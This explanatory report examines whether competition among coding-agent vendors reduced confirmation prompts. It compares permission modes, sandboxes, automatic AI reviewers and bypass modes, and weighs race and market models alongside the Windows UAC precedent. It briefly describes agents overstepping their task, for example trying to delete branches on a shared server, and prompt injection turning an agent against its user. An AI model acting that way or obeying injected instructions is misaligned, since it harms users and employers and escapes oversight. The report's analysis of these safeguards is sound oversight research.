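# Competition between coding agents and the decline of confirmation prompts

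## How coding agents ask for permission, and the claim about competition

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out a programming task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor. A coding agent changes things on the computer where it works, so its vendor has to decide which actions it can take immediately and which need the user's approval. A permission prompt, or confirmation, is a request that the user approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it.

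By default, Claude Code originally asked the user to confirm every file edit and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). During 2026, Anthropic and Cursor adopted defaults under which a second AI model checks many of the riskier steps instead of the user, and OpenAI began to offer a similar arrangement as an option. One proposed explanation is that vendors were competing for developers who dislike interruptions, and that safety suffered as a result. Testing this explanation requires knowing what the prompts did, what replaced them, and why else they might have disappeared.

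### What an agent can reach

When a developer starts Claude Code in a project folder, the agent can edit its files and run any command the developer could type, including build tools, package managers and scripts. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, in which the model may chain dozens of actions, using each result to choose the next. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor's account of its own system, Gomes and McPeak add that agents on a developer's machine often run close to passwords and have access to production systems, the live services that customers use.

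Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can easily undo its edits. Those copies can't restore a database the agent has emptied or take back a secret it has sent to a stranger's server.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, taking a harmful or unauthorised step while trying to complete a legitimate task. In one example, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The agent may misjudge what a command will affect. It may follow a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads and meant to turn it against its user. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

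### One task, step by step

A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test, install a missing package, and push the change. Pushing sends the new version of the code to the shared copy, often on a site such as GitHub. Anthropic breaks fixing the test into six steps: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before most edits, shell commands and network access. Reading and searching normally bring up no prompt, but running the tests does. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows the command `npm test`, a short description and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. The edit, the installation, the second test run, the commit (which records the change locally) and the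 push each bring up another prompt. If the agent issues its commands one at a time and the developer always answers with a plain yes, the developer sees about half a dozen prompts during this small repair.

The prompts for running tests and pushing code look much alike, although a test run usually stays on the developer's machine and a push reaches colleagues. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the engineer Addy Osmani says the weak point of supervised work is that every approval feels the same, whatever is being approved.

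### The alternatives to asking each time

A permission mode is a setting that determines which actions run immediately, which need approval, and who gives that approval. Besides Manual mode, Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes an intermediate mode that allows file edits without approval but still prompts for most commands. Vendors have four broader ways to reduce prompts, which they often combine.

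An allow rule is a user's standing permission for an agent to run a given kind of command without a prompt. Choosing "don't ask again" for `npm test` saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project. How much a rule permits depends on its wording. A rule for `git log` only lets the agent read history, while a rule for everything that starts with `git` also lets it push. A rule for everything that starts with `python` permits nearly anything, because a Python script can delete files or contact any server.

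A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on the files and network an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents it as a way to set boundaries in advance instead of asking about each command. In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what Codex can do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask. Under the usual settings for a project with version control, Codex edits files and runs tests inside the project without asking. Installing a package needs the network, which the sandbox blocks, so Codex asks. It also has to leave the sandbox to commit, because the folder where git keeps its records is read-only. According to *Run Modes*, Cursor's sandbox allows access to the common package registries by default, so the same installation can run there without a prompt.

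An automatic reviewer is a separate AI model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, while OpenAI and Cursor both call theirs Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That description fits Codex well, because its reviewer receives only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. By the same measures, a user who approves everything without reading has a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero.

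Bypass mode lets actions run with no prompt and no review. Developers often call it "YOLO mode", and OpenAI's coding agent accepts `--yolo` as a command-line option. Cursor calls it Run Everything. Claude Code still makes a few checks in this mode, for example before a command that would delete the user's home folder, but Anthropic tells users to run the mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine.

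The table follows the three parts of the task through five arrangements.

| | Claude Code, Manual | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, usual settings | Cursor, Auto-review | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Asks the user | Reviewer decides | Runs in the sandbox | Runs in the sandbox | Runs |
| Install a package | Asks the user | Reviewer decides; allows packages the project already lists | Asks the user | Runs in the sandbox if the registry is on the open list | Runs |
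| Push the change | Asks the user | Reviewer decides; allows ordinary pushes to the project's own repository | Asks the user | Runs in the sandbox if it can; otherwise reviewer decides | Runs |

Fewer prompts do not necessarily mean weaker protection. Codex users can turn off every approval prompt but leave the sandbox on, so the agent never asks for permission and still cannot reach the network. Developers who want a prompt for particular actions can keep Anthropic's auto mode on and add a rule that restores the prompt for `git push`, though Anthropic warns that such a rule misses pushes the agent writes in an unusual form.

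### Why the default matters most

The default mode is the permission mode in which a new session starts if the user hasn't chosen one. In a terminal, Claude Code uses the mode specified in the launch command or, failing that, in the user's or organisation's settings. It uses its built-in default only if neither specifies a mode. A vendor that changes the default therefore affects everyone who never chooses a mode, whereas adding a new option to the menu doesn't affect them.

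According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people on the affected plans who had not set a mode began new sessions in auto mode, while those who had set one kept it, in some cases after being asked once whether to switch. Cursor made Auto-review the default for new users and left existing users to turn it on. It also removed "Ask Every Time" as an option for new users, who can still get the same behaviour through the slightly obscure step of selecting the allowlist mode and leaving the list empty. David Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) puts the choice of default mode, and who may change it, first among the questions an organisation should settle.

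Defaults also matter because vendors set them. Only vendors' choices can show that vendors are giving way to competition, and switching to bypass mode is the developer's choice.

### The claim, in four links

Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, makes the claim about competition openly. Its author writes that coding agents no longer compete on model ability alone, and that they also compete on where the approval boundaries sit and how much friction a vendor can remove before people stop trusting the product. The post offers no evidence from inside any vendor. Another commentator, poojithamarreddy, in *The Agentic Coding Tool Wars*, compares four rival tools and sums up Claude Code's approach as "Deliberate friction as a feature". Both writers treat the prompt as a point on which products differ. The further step, that rivalry removed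 the prompts and made the tools more dangerous, needs four things to be true:

1. Users compare tools by how often they interrupt.
2. Vendors notice and respond.
3. Prompts fall as a result.
4. Safety falls with them.

The claim could be only partly true. Competition may have led vendors to remove prompts that protected nobody, in which case no safety was lost. Or safety may have fallen for reasons that have little to do with competition.

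### Rival explanations

Approval fatigue occurs when users see so many similar prompts that they stop paying attention and approve without reading. If it is severe, the prompt is a poor safeguard, and even a vendor with no competitors would have reason to replace it. Anthropic made this argument before it changed any default. InfoQ (2025) reported it in November 2025, in an article on Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic therefore did not invent the argument to excuse the later change, but competition could still have contributed to that change, since rival coding agents were already on sale.

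Models have also become more capable. A more capable model should need less correction as an agent, and it is also a better reviewer. Anthropic does not offer auto mode on some of its older models, which fits this explanation.

Confirmation prompts are more disruptive during longer tasks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the company's old default as safe but noted that users could not start a large job and walk away. An agent that stops for approval three minutes into a two-hour job may sit idle until the user returns.

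Vendors use these tools themselves. Auto mode is the default for Anthropic's staff, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a company configuration that turns on the automatic reviewer and forbids work outside the sandbox. Engineers who find a permission setup tolerable at work may well ship it to customers.

The last explanation is that users had already switched the prompts off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how users who lose patience with Codex defeat its safeguards by switching to full access, writing overly broad allow rules, or approving commands they do not understand. On this account, the vendor was choosing between an automatic reviewer and, for many users, no review.

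Most of these explanations come from the vendors, who have an interest in giving safety reasons for a change that also helps sales. The explanations also overlap with competition. A developer who is tired of prompts can stop reading them, turn them off, or switch products, and the vendor loses a customer only if the developer switches. Vendors also compete to support long unattended tasks.

### What would count as evidence

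Both the competition claim and its rivals predict complaints about prompts, so complaints do little to show which is right. Evidence that users compare tools would have to come from people who mention a competitor's behaviour, and ideally from people who switched tools because of it. The claim would be weaker if developers complained about prompts but chose tools by model quality or price. Advertising is weaker evidence because it only shows what a company thinks buyers want, as when Cursor said its *Auto-review Run Mode* would allow longer work "with fewer approval prompts".

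The best evidence that vendors were responding to competition would be a document, or a statement from someone involved, that ties a decision to a rival's prompts or to lost customers. Timing is suggestive at most, because three vendors that reduce prompts within months of one another may be copying each other, or may all have received good enough models at about the same time. Evidence that a vendor had planned the change before its rivals made it, or had adopted it for its own staff first, would count against competition as the main cause.

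A decline in confirmation prompts can be measured by counting prompts per task, before and after a change, among people who use the default settings. Mode names are a poor guide because a mode's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode listed pushing straight to the main branch among the actions the mode's reviewer blocks by default, but by November 2026 its documentation listed such pushes among the actions the reviewer allows. It is harder to establish that competition caused any decline, because that requires guessing what the same vendor would have done without rivals.

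The choice of baseline matters most when judging safety. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) says that unrestricted access risks harm, while frequent prompts burden users and block agents. The claim would be supported if the automatic reviewer missed a larger share of harmful actions than actual users did when answering prompts, and an equal or smaller share would count against it. Comparing the reviewer with an ideal user who reads every command would bias the test toward finding a loss, while comparing it only with bypass mode would bias it the other way. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is an improvement for users who had been skipping permissions and arguably a step back for those who had carefully checked every action. The developer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but objects that an automatic reviewer lets some harmful actions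 through.

Even if a lower miss rate made each action less risky, total harm could rise, because an agent that no longer stops to ask permission can take many more actions in a day. Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much work the agents did.

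## What economic models and the Windows prompt precedent predict

Within an hour of installing a coding agent, developers know how much permission prompts interrupt their work, and they can try a rival tool the same afternoon to compare. They need far longer to learn how useful the prompts are, because they can't compare accident rates in an afternoon. If an agent does serious damage once in ten thousand tasks (an invented figure), most developers will never see it happen, and the few who do can't tell whether the vendor was careless or unlucky. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for AI risks in general, where evidence emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

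Part of the damage also harms people who never chose the tool. When an agent empties a live database, the developer's employer loses the data and the employer's customers lose the service, while the vendor may lose one account and some reputation. Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it an externality. A buyer who doesn't bear all of the harm tends to give too much weight to the interruption of a confirmation prompt and too little to the accident it might prevent, and a vendor competing for such buyers has a reason to do the same.

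In theory, competition doesn't inevitably reduce safety. It makes developers less careful in some models, but in at least one it makes them spend more on safety than they would if they acted together.

### A race in which caution costs the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known pessimistic model. The model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but according to the paper, it also applies to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

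In the model, n teams compete. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level p between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e ("enmity") is how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

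Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included, and that all have settled on the same p. One team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth p × e to it, because the project succeeds with probability p and the team's own success is worth e more than a rival's. Against this gain of εpe/μ stands the added chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

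p = μ / (e × n), or p = 1 if μ is at least e × n.

With two teams and both e and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and it rises to 80% with five teams. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they take full precautions and the risk disappears. A small μ is dangerous because the teams are so close in capability that a little less caution can decide the race.

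In this model, information about capabilities increases the risk. If each of the two teams knows its own capability, or both teams', the chance of disaster in the same example rises from 50% to 67%. When capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until no team gains from cutting further. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. This is because only weak teams then take the risk of cutting precautions, and a weak team rarely wins against many opponents.

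A more recent model, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), separates two reasons AI labs race. They compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the hazard its own speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, whereas a rule binding all three would stretch it to 69. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule, but the contest's share falls to 65% when averaged over both orders of removal, and to 44% if the assumed danger is lower. These figures depend on assumptions about catastrophe and don't measure the effect of competition on prompts, but the same two motives could apply to coding agents. A vendor might drop prompts to win a rival's customers or because others bear some of the harm from accidents,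 and a remedy for one motive can leave the other in place. Gan also finds that restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow down only part of the way.

### A market in which accidents cost the seller

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents the more optimistic model, in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that use it to serve their customers. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it may give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to fines.

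The supplier first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, the firms add safety training of their own, and finally they compete by choosing how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit is

a + b / D^β,

where D is the amount of effective safety training behind its model, b is the accident cost that training can reduce, β describes how quickly training reduces it, and a is everything else. Accidents in this market work like an expensive ingredient. A firm that has fewer of them produces more cheaply and takes sales from its rivals.

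If the supplier has done little, each firm adds training until

D = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of a unit of training and A measures how strongly the firm's profit responds to its own unit cost. Competition enters through A. If all the firms acted as one, they would ignore sales that one member took from another, because those add nothing to joint profit. A firm on its own counts them. The ratio of the competing firm's incentive to the joint one works out at (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ), where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, describes how easily customers substitute one firm's product for another's. With γ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.33 for two firms and 2.33 for five. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

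The comparison here is with an industry that coordinates its spending, not with a market that has fewer sellers. Tsoy notes that each firm's safety level falls as the number of rivals grows, because each firm sells and earns less. With γ at 0.5, going from two firms to five lowers A by about a third. The supplier's spending rises instead, since one safer model benefits every firm that buys it. The supplier may still spend too little, because it recovers only part of that benefit in fees.

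### Which assumptions fit coding agents

The models differ most on how safety affects the product. In the race model, each unit of caution reduces progress by one unit, while Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful. The race model fits permission prompts, which protect the user only by stopping the agent. Automatic reviewers and sandboxes are closer to Tsoy's safety training because most of the burden falls on the vendor, in computing power and engineering, although false alarms still take up the user's time. Both models could therefore be right about different safeguards, with competition reducing the use of prompts while encouraging vendors to spend on their replacements.

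Tsoy's market is a more realistic model of the prize, because coding-agent vendors divide a market rather than race to a single finish. A developer can use two tools at once, or leave one and come back next month. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and studies limited errors. The usual coding-agent accidents, such as a deleted branch or a leaked password, resemble those errors more than the disaster that ends the race for everyone.

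The racing model's assumptions about information fit coding agents better. Anyone can install a rival's agent and read its default settings, so vendors know a good deal about one another's precautions, at least the ones users can see.

Neither model establishes who bears the losses when a coding agent causes an accident. In Tsoy's main model, the firms bear the accident costs that matter to the result. With coding agents, the user or the employer normally suffers the first loss, and the vendor's share depends on whether customers leave, demand refunds or post about it. The vendor may lose a lot if a developer describes a spectacular deletion online, but it loses nothing from a leaked key that nobody traces to the agent.

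Tsoy also analyzes how liability would affect safety spending. If a regulator moves part of an existing liability from the firms to the supplier, safety spending stays the same because the supplier raises its fee to cover the expected claims. New liability, for harm that neither party used to pay for, raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If training can prevent few of them, the liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and spending can fall.

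For coding agents, moving a loss between vendor and employer should therefore matter little if the employer knows the risk and can bargain over the price. Employers often won't know the risk, for the same reasons that accidents are hard to compare. The employer's customers, whose data the agent may expose, take no part in the bargain.

### A worked example with two vendors

Whether a vendor gains by cutting confirmation prompts depends on how much of the resulting harm it bears, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two vendors share 100 users, each worth 1 to their vendor. If both vendors keep their prompts or both cut them, each gets 50 users. If only one cuts prompts, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Cutting prompts causes expected harm of 0.5 per user, and the vendor bears a share s of that harm, between 0 and 1. The table gives one vendor's profit.

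| | Rival keeps prompts | Rival cuts prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor keeps prompts | 50 | 30 |
| Vendor cuts prompts | 70 − 35s | 50 − 25s |

If the rival keeps its prompts, cutting pays when 70 − 35s is more than 50, which means s below 0.571. If the rival has already cut, cutting pays when 50 − 25s is more than 30, which means s below 0.8. This gives three ranges:

- Below 0.571, each vendor does better by cutting whatever its rival does. Both cut, and both end up poorer. At s = 0.4 each earns 40 instead of 50, so a rule that made both keep their prompts would suit them both.
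- Between 0.571 and 0.8, a vendor does best by matching its rival. Both keeping prompts is stable, and so is both cutting them. If one vendor underestimates the harm and cuts, the other has reason to follow.
- Above 0.8, each vendor does better by keeping its prompts whatever its rival does.

A single vendor that would have all 100 users with or without prompts would keep the prompts at any s above zero, because removing them would gain it no customers and leave it bearing some of the harm. In this example, vendors therefore remove prompts only because they compete. Real monopolists might remove them too, since customers may pay more for an agent that interrupts them less.

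The example also assumes that prompts prevent all the harm, which approval fatigue makes doubtful. Suppose users approve so carelessly that expected harm is 0.4 per user even with prompts. Cutting prompts is then more profitable than keeping them at every value of s, whether or not the rival has cut them. In a competitive market, even a vendor that paid for every accident (s = 1) would drop prompts that prevented so little harm.

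Both vendors might also have an automatic reviewer that attracts users as well as cutting prompts does, reduces expected harm to 0.1 per user, and costs the vendor 0.1 per user to run. A vendor would then earn 0.9 − 0.1s per user with the reviewer and 1 − 0.5s with neither prompts nor review. The reviewer is more profitable only if s is above 0.25. Below that, it costs the vendor more to run than it saves in accident losses.

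With a reviewer this good, a vendor always earns more by adopting it than by keeping prompts: at least 56 against 50 if its rival still prompts, and at least 40 against 30 if its rival has stopped. The effect on safety depends on where the market started. Total expected harm is 0 if both vendors keep prompts, 50 if both cut them and 10 if both use the reviewer. If s is between 0.25 and 0.571, the reviewer lowers harm from 50 to 10. If s is above 0.8, it raises harm from 0 to 10, because vendors that would have kept their prompts now drop them. A liability rule that raised s from 0.2 to 0.3 would lead vendors to adopt the reviewer but not to restore prompts.

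Experiments would have to show whether real reviewers prevent four fifths of the harm, as the modelled reviewer does. A more immediate problem is that nobody knows the value of s. An older case, in which a company toned down its prompts under public pressure from a rival, shows what kind of evidence survives about a vendor's reasons.

### User Account Control in Windows

Windows Vista, released to the public in early 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC). Most home computers had a single account with full administrative rights, so any program could alter the system unnoticed. UAC ran programs with ordinary rights until the user approved more. Before a program changed something that affected the whole computer, Windows dimmed the screen and showed a box where the user could allow or cancel the change.

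Protection was only part of the purpose of User Account Control (UAC). David Cross of Microsoft told a security conference in April 2008 that the company had built UAC "to annoy users", according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec*. The idea was that irritated customers would press software makers to stop writing programs that needed administrative rights. In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Microsoft engineer Russinovich likewise says the main goal was to get more people to work with ordinary rights, and describes the approval box as a convenience that saved them from switching accounts.

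#### Complaints, an advertisement and Microsoft's data

According to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*, user complaints forced Microsoft to reduce the number of prompts even before Vista's release. One member of Microsoft's feedback panel disliked having to keep confirming instructions they had just given the computer.

Apple's advertisement first aired on American television in February 2007, according to MacRumors' *New 'Security' Get-a-Mac Ad Targets Vista* (2007). Adweek's *Get a Mac* describes a Secret Service-style bodyguard who stands beside the man playing the PC and makes him cancel or allow everything he says to the Mac. In *Windows Vista Diary*, the reviewer Wolfe (2007) wrote that he had forgotten how annoying the prompts were until the advertisement reminded him. Apple offered fewer interruptions without asking buyers to accept less safety.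 In its *Get a Mac Campaign* (2006), it had already told Windows users about 114,000 PC viruses and called Macs "just safer".

In October 2008, Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, published the company's own figures in *User Account Control*. In Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one prompt. A session was the time from logging on to logging off, up to a day. After Vista's first service pack, the share was a third. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149 as software makers rewrote their products. To that extent, Cross's plan had worked, and prompts became rarer even though the rule that produced them was not weakened.

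Users with administrative rights approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the service pack. Those rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. A laboratory study gives stronger evidence of inattention. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit, a problem also called approval fatigue. Even so, 88% of Vista users left UAC switched on, according to a Microsoft figure reported by Gizmodo.

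#### The quieter default

In Windows 7, Microsoft replaced the choice between prompts and no prompts with four settings. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, the default still showed a prompt when an outside program asked for administrative rights, for example to install itself, but no longer when users changed Windows settings themselves. To avoid those prompts, Windows silently granted administrative rights to many of its own programs if they carried the Windows signature and sat in a protected folder.

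Users had also asked for a way to exempt programs of their choice, much like an allow rule in a coding agent. Microsoft refused because, according to Russinovich, software makers would have had their installers exempt their own programs and would have stopped fixing the programs.

Microsoft tested the default before adopting it for the public beta. *Update on UAC*, a post by DeVaan, another senior Windows manager, describes two groups of ordinary users working with an early build, one with Vista's setting and one with the quieter setting. People found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. More than two prompts appeared in one session in 6.7 with Vista's setting and one in 24 with the quieter one. The groups did not differ meaningfully in malware infections, measured by how often Microsoft's own security tool had to remove something.

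DeVaan doesn't give the size of the groups or the number of infections. If infections were rare, a test large enough to count prompts could have been far too small to detect a difference in harm. Even a sincere vendor that relies on such a test will clearly see the benefit of removing prompts but little of the harm.

#### The security criticism

In January 2009 the blogger Long Zheng showed that a program could switch off the prompts in the Windows 7 beta without the user's knowledge, by sending fake keystrokes to the control panel. This worked because changing Windows settings no longer needed approval, and the UAC level was itself a Windows setting. Microsoft first defended the design, with DeVaan replying that this was not a vulnerability, since malicious software would already have to be running on the computer, and that UAC was "not a security boundary". Most of the dozens of readers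 who commented below his reply wanted one extra prompt, for changes to the UAC level itself, and pointed out that hardly anyone would ever see it.

Within about a day, Microsoft gave way and announced two changes in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up*. The control panel would run with protection against simulated keystrokes, a fix already under way, and any change to the UAC level would need confirmation. Microsoft attributed the second change directly to the feedback. Prince (2009), in *Microsoft Agrees to Additional Windows 7 UAC Change to Address Concerns*, called the decision something of a reversal. Zheng, in istartedsomething's *Microsoft changes Windows 7 UAC control* (2009), advised beta users to choose the strictest setting until the corrected version arrived.

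Russinovich acknowledged later in 2009 that an outside program could still gain administrative rights by inserting its code into a Windows program that received them automatically. He also maintained that malware could trick even careful users into approving it under Vista's stricter setting. The quieter default therefore gave up some protection, but less than it would have if the stricter prompts had always stopped malware.

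#### How far the rival mattered

Microsoft noticed Apple's commercials. In his post, Fathi asks whether anyone has seen a television commercial about UAC. Visual Studio Magazine's *PDC* (2008) reported that in the same month Steven Sinofsky, the head of Windows development, listed the sources of feedback on Vista as reviews, the press, a few bloggers and, to laughter, commercials. A speech transcript published by Microsoft contains almost the same remark.

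A company can notice a rival without changing its product in response. No statement from Microsoft in this record connects the Windows 7 default to Apple or to lost sales, though Microsoft did name outside criticism as the cause of the extra confirmation prompt. Microsoft had also begun to reduce prompts before Apple's advertisement existed, and its stated reasons, that users ignored prompts and were annoyed by them, would have applied without Apple. Bill Gates, asked about an earlier advertisement in the series, said he had never seen it, and *Programming Windows*, a history of the system, states that Microsoft silently ignored the campaign.

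Apple most likely drew more attention to an existing complaint. Microsoft's software ran on most personal computers, and the company still made its prompts less intrusive, which is evidence that a dominant vendor will do so under mild competition. Developers can change coding agents in minutes, whereas changing operating systems meant buying a new computer, or at least new software, so rivals may put more pressure on a coding-agent vendor than Apple ever put on Microsoft.

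### When vendors add warnings

Competition does not always push vendors towards fewer interruptions. Web browsers compete for users too, and Microsoft strengthened Internet Explorer's warnings over the same years. Fathi notes that from Windows XP Service Pack 2 onwards, the browser warned users before running a program from the internet. Internet Explorer 8 then added the SmartScreen Filter, which warns users about to visit a site it has identified as malicious. DeVaan presents the filter as a defence against malware and says other browsers had similar security steps.

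This is one case, described by the company that made the browser, and it contains no evidence that SmartScreen won or lost customers. But it suggests which warnings can survive in a competitive market. The filter checks addresses in the background and interrupts only when it finds something suspicious, so visitors to ordinary sites rarely see a warning. The confirmation that Microsoft added for changes to the UAC level also rarely interrupted people, whereas Vista's prompts mostly interrupted people who were doing what they had meant to do.

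### Predictions that separate the models

The models' predictions differ most clearly on what replaces the prompt. In a race, a vendor drops any safeguard that puts it at a competitive disadvantage, so prompts should give way to bypass modes with few other protections. If the vendor bears a large enough share of the harm from accidents, it should pay for safeguards that users barely notice. In the two-vendor example, the threshold was a share of 0.25. A vendor that pays to review actions by default is behaving as though it bears more than a trivial share of the harm.

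Competition and approval fatigue would also lead different vendors to cut prompts first. If competition is the cause and teams know only their own capability, the weakest teams take the greatest risks, so the vendor with the poorest model should cut prompts earliest and furthest. If approval fatigue is the cause, the vendor with the clearest data on ignored prompts or the best reviewer should move first, and that may well be a market leader.

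Vendors' responses to accidents offer another test. A vendor that bears much of the harm should tighten its safeguards after a well-publicised accident even if its rivals do nothing, much as Microsoft restored a prompt within days of public criticism. A vendor in a pure race would tighten them only if its rivals did too. If large business customers can see the risk and bargain over it, vendors should also offer them stricter settings than they offer individuals.

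The number of competitors is a poor test for telling the two models apart. More rivals usually reduce precautions in the race model, and they also reduce each firm's own safety spending in Tsoy's market model, though the supplier spends more on safety.

Finally, the explanations predict that different prompts will disappear. If vendors are responding to fatigue, they should remove the prompts that users approve almost every time and keep, or even add, rare ones before actions that are hard to undo. If they are competing only on the number of interruptions, they should remove the prompt before deleting a database as well as the prompt before running a test, because each counts as one interruption.

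## What release notes and default settings show

Release notes are good evidence of what a vendor changed and when, but poor evidence of why. They also list new options and new defaults side by side, although a new default affects far more users than a new option.

The table below covers Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, and GitHub Copilot as it runs in Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Microsoft owns GitHub, so the notes of both often describe the same release. The changes fall into five kinds:

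- New bypass: a way to skip prompts appears.
- Easier reach: users can skip prompts with less effort, or a stricter option becomes harder to find.
- New default: new sessions start in a different permission mode.
- Replacement: a sandbox or an automatic reviewer takes over decisions that users used to make.
- Tightening: the vendor adds a prompt, a warning or a restriction.

| Date | Product | Change | Kind |
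|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | VS Code | An experimental setting approves every tool automatically | New bypass |
| 11 September 2025 | VS Code | The agent has to ask before editing sensitive files, and users of the automatic-approval setting have to turn it on again | Tightening |
| 15 September 2025 | Codex | Three approval levels replace the earlier modes, with full access as one of the three | Easier reach |
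| 6 March 2026 | VS Code | Typing `/yolo` in the chat turns on automatic approval | Easier reach |
| 9 March 2026 | VS Code | A permissions menu appears, with Autopilot as a preview | New bypass |
| 24 March 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes an option on the Team plan | Replacement |
| 23 April 2026 | Codex | Auto-review becomes an option | Replacement |
| 22 May 2026 | Cursor | New users can no longer choose Ask Every Time | Easier reach |
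| 29 May 2026 | Cursor | Auto-review appears as the "recommended default" | Replacement and new default |
| 10 June 2026 | VS Code | Users can choose Autopilot without first changing a setting | Easier reach |
| 17 June 2026 | GitHub Copilot | Administrators can disable bypass mode | Tightening |
| 22 July 2026 | VS Code | A model can judge the risk of each action, as an option | Replacement |
| 14 August 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans | New default |
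| About early October 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes the default on every plan | New default |
| 1 October 2026 | Cursor | Users can require a prompt before the agent reads files outside the project | Tightening |
| Between late August and mid-November 2026 | Claude Code | Unattended runs with no chosen mode start in Manual mode | Tightening |

All three changes of default gave decisions to an automatic reviewer, and none made bypass mode the default. This counts against the most pessimistic account of the competition, in which vendors remove safeguards without replacing them. However, vendors did make bypass modes easier to reach, Microsoft most often.

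### Early ways to skip the prompts

In at least three of the four products, developers could turn the prompts off before any of the vendors offered an automatic reviewer. Claude Code had the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and VS Code 1.99 introduced an experimental setting that approved every tool in every project.

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes three levels of access for Codex. At the strictest level, Codex could read files but needed explicit approval to do more. At the middle level, called auto, it worked freely inside the project and asked before going outside it. The most permissive level, full access, let it read files anywhere and run commands with a network connection.

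OpenAI presented the three levels as a simplification. The table counts the change as easier reach because a shorter menu makes full access easier to find. But Codex also ran by default in a sandbox with the network off, so the middle level could spare users many prompts without exposing the whole machine. OpenAI was using a sandbox to reduce prompts six months before Anthropic launched auto mode.

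In March 2026, Microsoft made automatic approval much quicker to turn on. GitHub (2026) announced that users could type `/autoApprove` or `/yolo` into the chat, and suggested combining the command with VS Code's terminal sandbox. In August, Microsoft's *AI settings reference* still listed that sandbox as off by default, so typing `/yolo` alone removed the prompts without turning on the sandbox. Microsoft later limited the command to the current session, according to its *Manage approvals and permissions*, which describes VS Code in November 2026.

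### What Autopilot does

VS Code 1.111, released on 9 March 2026, put a permissions menu beside the chat box. GitHub (2026) listed its three levels as Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Under Default, VS Code showed a confirmation prompt before running tools that needed approval. Bypass Approvals removed those prompts. Autopilot also removed them, answered the agent's own questions and kept the agent working until the task was finished.

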